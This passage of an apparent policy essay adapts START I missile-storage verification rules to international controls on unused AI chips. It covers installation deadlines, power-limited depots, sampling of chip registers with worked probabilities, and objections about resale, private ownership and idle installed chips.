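Spares probably make up less of the unused stock than chips awaiting installation. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two, which leaves 4 to 8 million awaiting installation. A spare allowance of 2.25 percent on 16 million would be 360,000, less than a tenth of the 4 million awaiting installation.

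Most unused chips are new deliveries awaiting installation, so a limit on spares alone would miss them, and a limit high enough to include them would be too loose to control spares. An installation deadline could separate the two groups. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year the time had fallen to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI. A rule might give owners 90 days from delivery to install a chip, after which an uninstalled chip would count against their spare allowance. START I's 30-day limit on missile journeys similarly kept missiles from staying in transit indefinitely.

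Most companies would want to meet the deadline anyway. The Chip Letter, citing The Economist, reports that large cloud companies assume a chip stays in use for four to six years, while others think two to three years is more realistic. A $31,000 chip with a four-year life loses about $7,750 in value each year it sits unused, so 100,000 idle chips would cost their owner some $775 million a year. A company would rarely accept that loss to hoard chips, but a government preparing a breakout might.

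### What could replace 100 kilometres

START I's distance requirement added a few hours of delay, which would make almost no difference for chips. If installing the chips takes three weeks, a drive of two and a half hours adds half a percent to the total time.

A stored chip needs a slot in a rack with electricity, cooling and a fast network connection before it can be used, just as a stored missile needs a launcher. An owner can therefore quickly bring into use only as many stored chips as it has vacant slots.

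Spare power capacity gives a rough count of vacant slots. An H100 uses 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, so each slot needs around 1.4 kilowatts. One megawatt of vacant capacity could therefore run about 700 H100s. The owner in the earlier example would need a little over 3 megawatts to switch on all 2,250 spares without turning anything else off.

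A storage rule could therefore keep large stocks of unused chips out of sites with the spare space and power to run them, wherever those sites are. The data centre might keep one month's replacements, 750 chips, much as a missile base could keep two spares of each type. The other 1,500 would be in a depot without enough electricity to run them. Any transfer would require 14 days' notice, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, which would give far more warning than placing the depot a day's drive away. Inspectors could check the depot's grid connection and look for generators and cooling equipment.

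This rule would be harder to apply than a distance requirement. Companies prepare data center halls before the chips arrive, so a growing company always has some vacant capacity. An owner could also replace old chips with newer ones, or divert electricity from a nearby factory. Each of these steps takes work that satellites might detect or employees might notice, so the rule would be better at giving warning of a breakout than at preventing one.

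### Where the stores may be

A list of permitted places for unused chips would include packaging plants, board and server factories, declared data centres, repair plants and destruction sites. *ReviveMoE* notes that many of the hardware failures IBM recorded needed the vendor's attention, so repair plants have to be on the list. Chips have an obvious reason to be at all these places. General-purpose depots are different, because a government could declare as many as it liked.

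START I capped the number of storage and repair sites because each additional site spreads a fixed number of inspections more thinly. The same reasoning applies to chip depots. A low cap looks workable because a few regional depots could supply many computing sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of over 500 supercomputers and clusters of AI chips. START I's cap of 50 was at least five times the number of sites either side used, which is a reason to set the cap on chip depots closer to the number needed.

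Many chip owners are outside the large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small companies that place their chips in large data centres. Shared depots would likewise bring their spare chips together. The paper also advises against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where verification would be much harder, and this applies to depots too.

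### Checking a register by sample

Inspectors could read every serial number on 250 missiles, but not on a million chips. They can test a register by choosing entries at random and asking to see those chips. Suppose that a register lists 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of the missing chips is about 95 percent:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The required sample depends mostly on the share that is missing, not on the length of the register, as these approximate figures show.

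| Chips on the register | Chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 29,500 |

Random checks work well if the concern is theft of a given share of the stock, but poorly if a fixed number of missing chips is dangerous. A hundred H100s would need about four months to reach 10²⁴ operations, whether they came from a stock of 10,000 or of a million, but an inspector would have to examine nearly a hundred times as many chips in the larger stock to be as likely to find the gap. Random checks alone therefore cannot protect a very large register against small diversions, and the rule would have to rely more on container seals, reports from employees and the controls on transfers.

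The inspectors also need to choose the serial numbers after the owner submits the register, and to see those chips soon afterward. Otherwise the owner could borrow replacements or alter the list.

### Why one missile is a violation and one chip is not

START I could treat one misplaced missile as a breach because a missile is large, rare and dangerous by itself. AI chips differ in all three respects, and in several others that affect the design of a storage rule.

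| | Spare mobile missile | Unused AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At most 250 a side | Millions |
| What one can do | Carry up to ten warheads | One H100 needs 32 years to reach 10²⁴ operations |
| What it needs | A launcher | A powered, cooled and networked slot |
| Time to bring into use | Hours | Weeks to months |
| Where counting can start | Missile factory | Packaging plant |
| Owner | A government | Mostly companies |
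| Resale | None | Common |
| Loss of value in storage | Slow, as the fuel ages | Fast, over two to six years |
| Use from a distance | None | Easy, once installed |

Ordinary mistakes would make a one-chip rule unworkable. Suppose that an honest owner's register of a million chips is wrong for 1,000 of them, perhaps because technicians replaced chips and forgot to record it. Inspectors who sampled 300 chips would find at least one misplaced chip, and so accuse the owner, 26 percent of the time.

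A tolerance solves part of the problem. If inspectors examined 600 chips and opened a formal inquiry only when three or more were missing, they would wrongly pursue this honest owner about 2 percent of the time. They would still catch an owner with 1 percent of the chips missing about 94 percent of the time. If only one or two chips were missing, the owner would get a few days to find them or correct the entries. But a careful cheat could learn the tolerance and take slightly less each year, so the parties would need to carry unresolved gaps forward in the accounts instead of forgiving them after each inspection.

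The location rule can keep more of the force it had under START I if it applies to a quantity of chips. Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example of a set that exceeds their threshold of 16. An inspector who found three such servers in an unlisted warehouse would have proof of a breach without knowing how many chips the country owned. An owner could evade the rule by putting 16 chips in each of a hundred garages. The draft forbids splitting up chips to evade the threshold, but intent is difficult to prove. A limit on the total that any owner may keep outside declared facilities would be easier to enforce, provided that owners could not get around it by setting up shell companies.

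### Objections

START I bound governments that owned the missiles, whereas companies own most AI chips. But ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own around one-third of the world's AI computing capacity, so a register could cover a large part of the stock by starting with a few firms. Governments also already supervise some private plants closely. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Their draft leaves chips in private hands, although small owners might have to move theirs into a larger data centre and use them remotely, which would be a drawback for universities that value having their machines on site.

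Companies would also worry about trade secrets, since a register of unused chips would show how fast a company plans to expand and which suppliers have failed it. The START I parties kept notices containing missile serial numbers from the public, and chip registers could also be confidential, with only national totals published. Checking a depot is also less intrusive than inspecting a running data centre, because a boxed chip is not processing a customer's data or an AI model. But the foreign government that receives the register may want to help the company's competitors, and keeping the register from the public would not prevent that.

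Chips sold before the rule took effect are a harder problem, as were missiles built before monitors reached Votkinsk. Estimates from sales data could expose a grossly false declaration but not a moderately false one. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have ranges that run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it. An estimate of 2 million chips would therefore be consistent with anything from about 1.3 million to 3 million, so a country with 2 million could leave several hundred thousand out of its declaration without contradicting the estimate.

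Growth in the world's computing capacity would partly offset the problem of chips missed in the opening count. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. At that rate, a hidden stock equal to 10 percent of the total would shrink to about 1 percent of the total after two years. Under an agreement that limited production, however, the hidden chips would keep much more of their relative value, so an accurate opening count would matter more. Scher and colleagues' draft allows such limits.

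Resale makes the register harder to maintain. Scher and colleagues would approve chip sales between participating countries by default, but track them, and would ban unauthorized resale of parts from discarded chips. They ask governments to make only a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of single chips. A stricter rule could work like vehicle registration and hold the seller responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms receipt, which would give sellers a reason to find out who the buyer is.

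It would be risky to drop chips from the register because of their age, so an owner should be able to remove one only by having it destroyed under supervision. Goedecke found no evidence that the Summit supercomputer had needed wholesale replacement of its more than 27,000 Nvidia chips between 2018 and 2024, so old chips can go on working. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, which could make an old stock more useful even as its market price falls. Some owners would object that chips become obsolete before the register is accurate. Counting in H100-equivalents partly addresses this, since an old chip uses up less of any ceiling than a new one.

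The hardest objection to answer is that the most readily available reserve is idle chips that are already installed, rather than chips in storage. An installed chip that is idle today could join a training run within minutes, without being moved and without anyone breaking a seal. Developers already use chips remotely, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from other companies, according to Epoch AI.

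The reserve of installed chips may be larger than the stock of boxed spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyzes two and a half years of chip errors on Delta, a research computer, and projects that operators of larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than their work requires, to cover machines that are down. For 100,000 chips' worth of work, that means 5,000 to 20,000 extra installed chips, compared with 2,250 boxed spares.

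START I treated every deployed launcher as loaded, and a chip rule could likewise treat every installed chip as in use. That would settle how to count the chips but would not reveal what they were doing, so an owner could comply with every storage rule and still start a banned training run on installed chips. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor use at declared sites. Where inspectors could not verify how chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.
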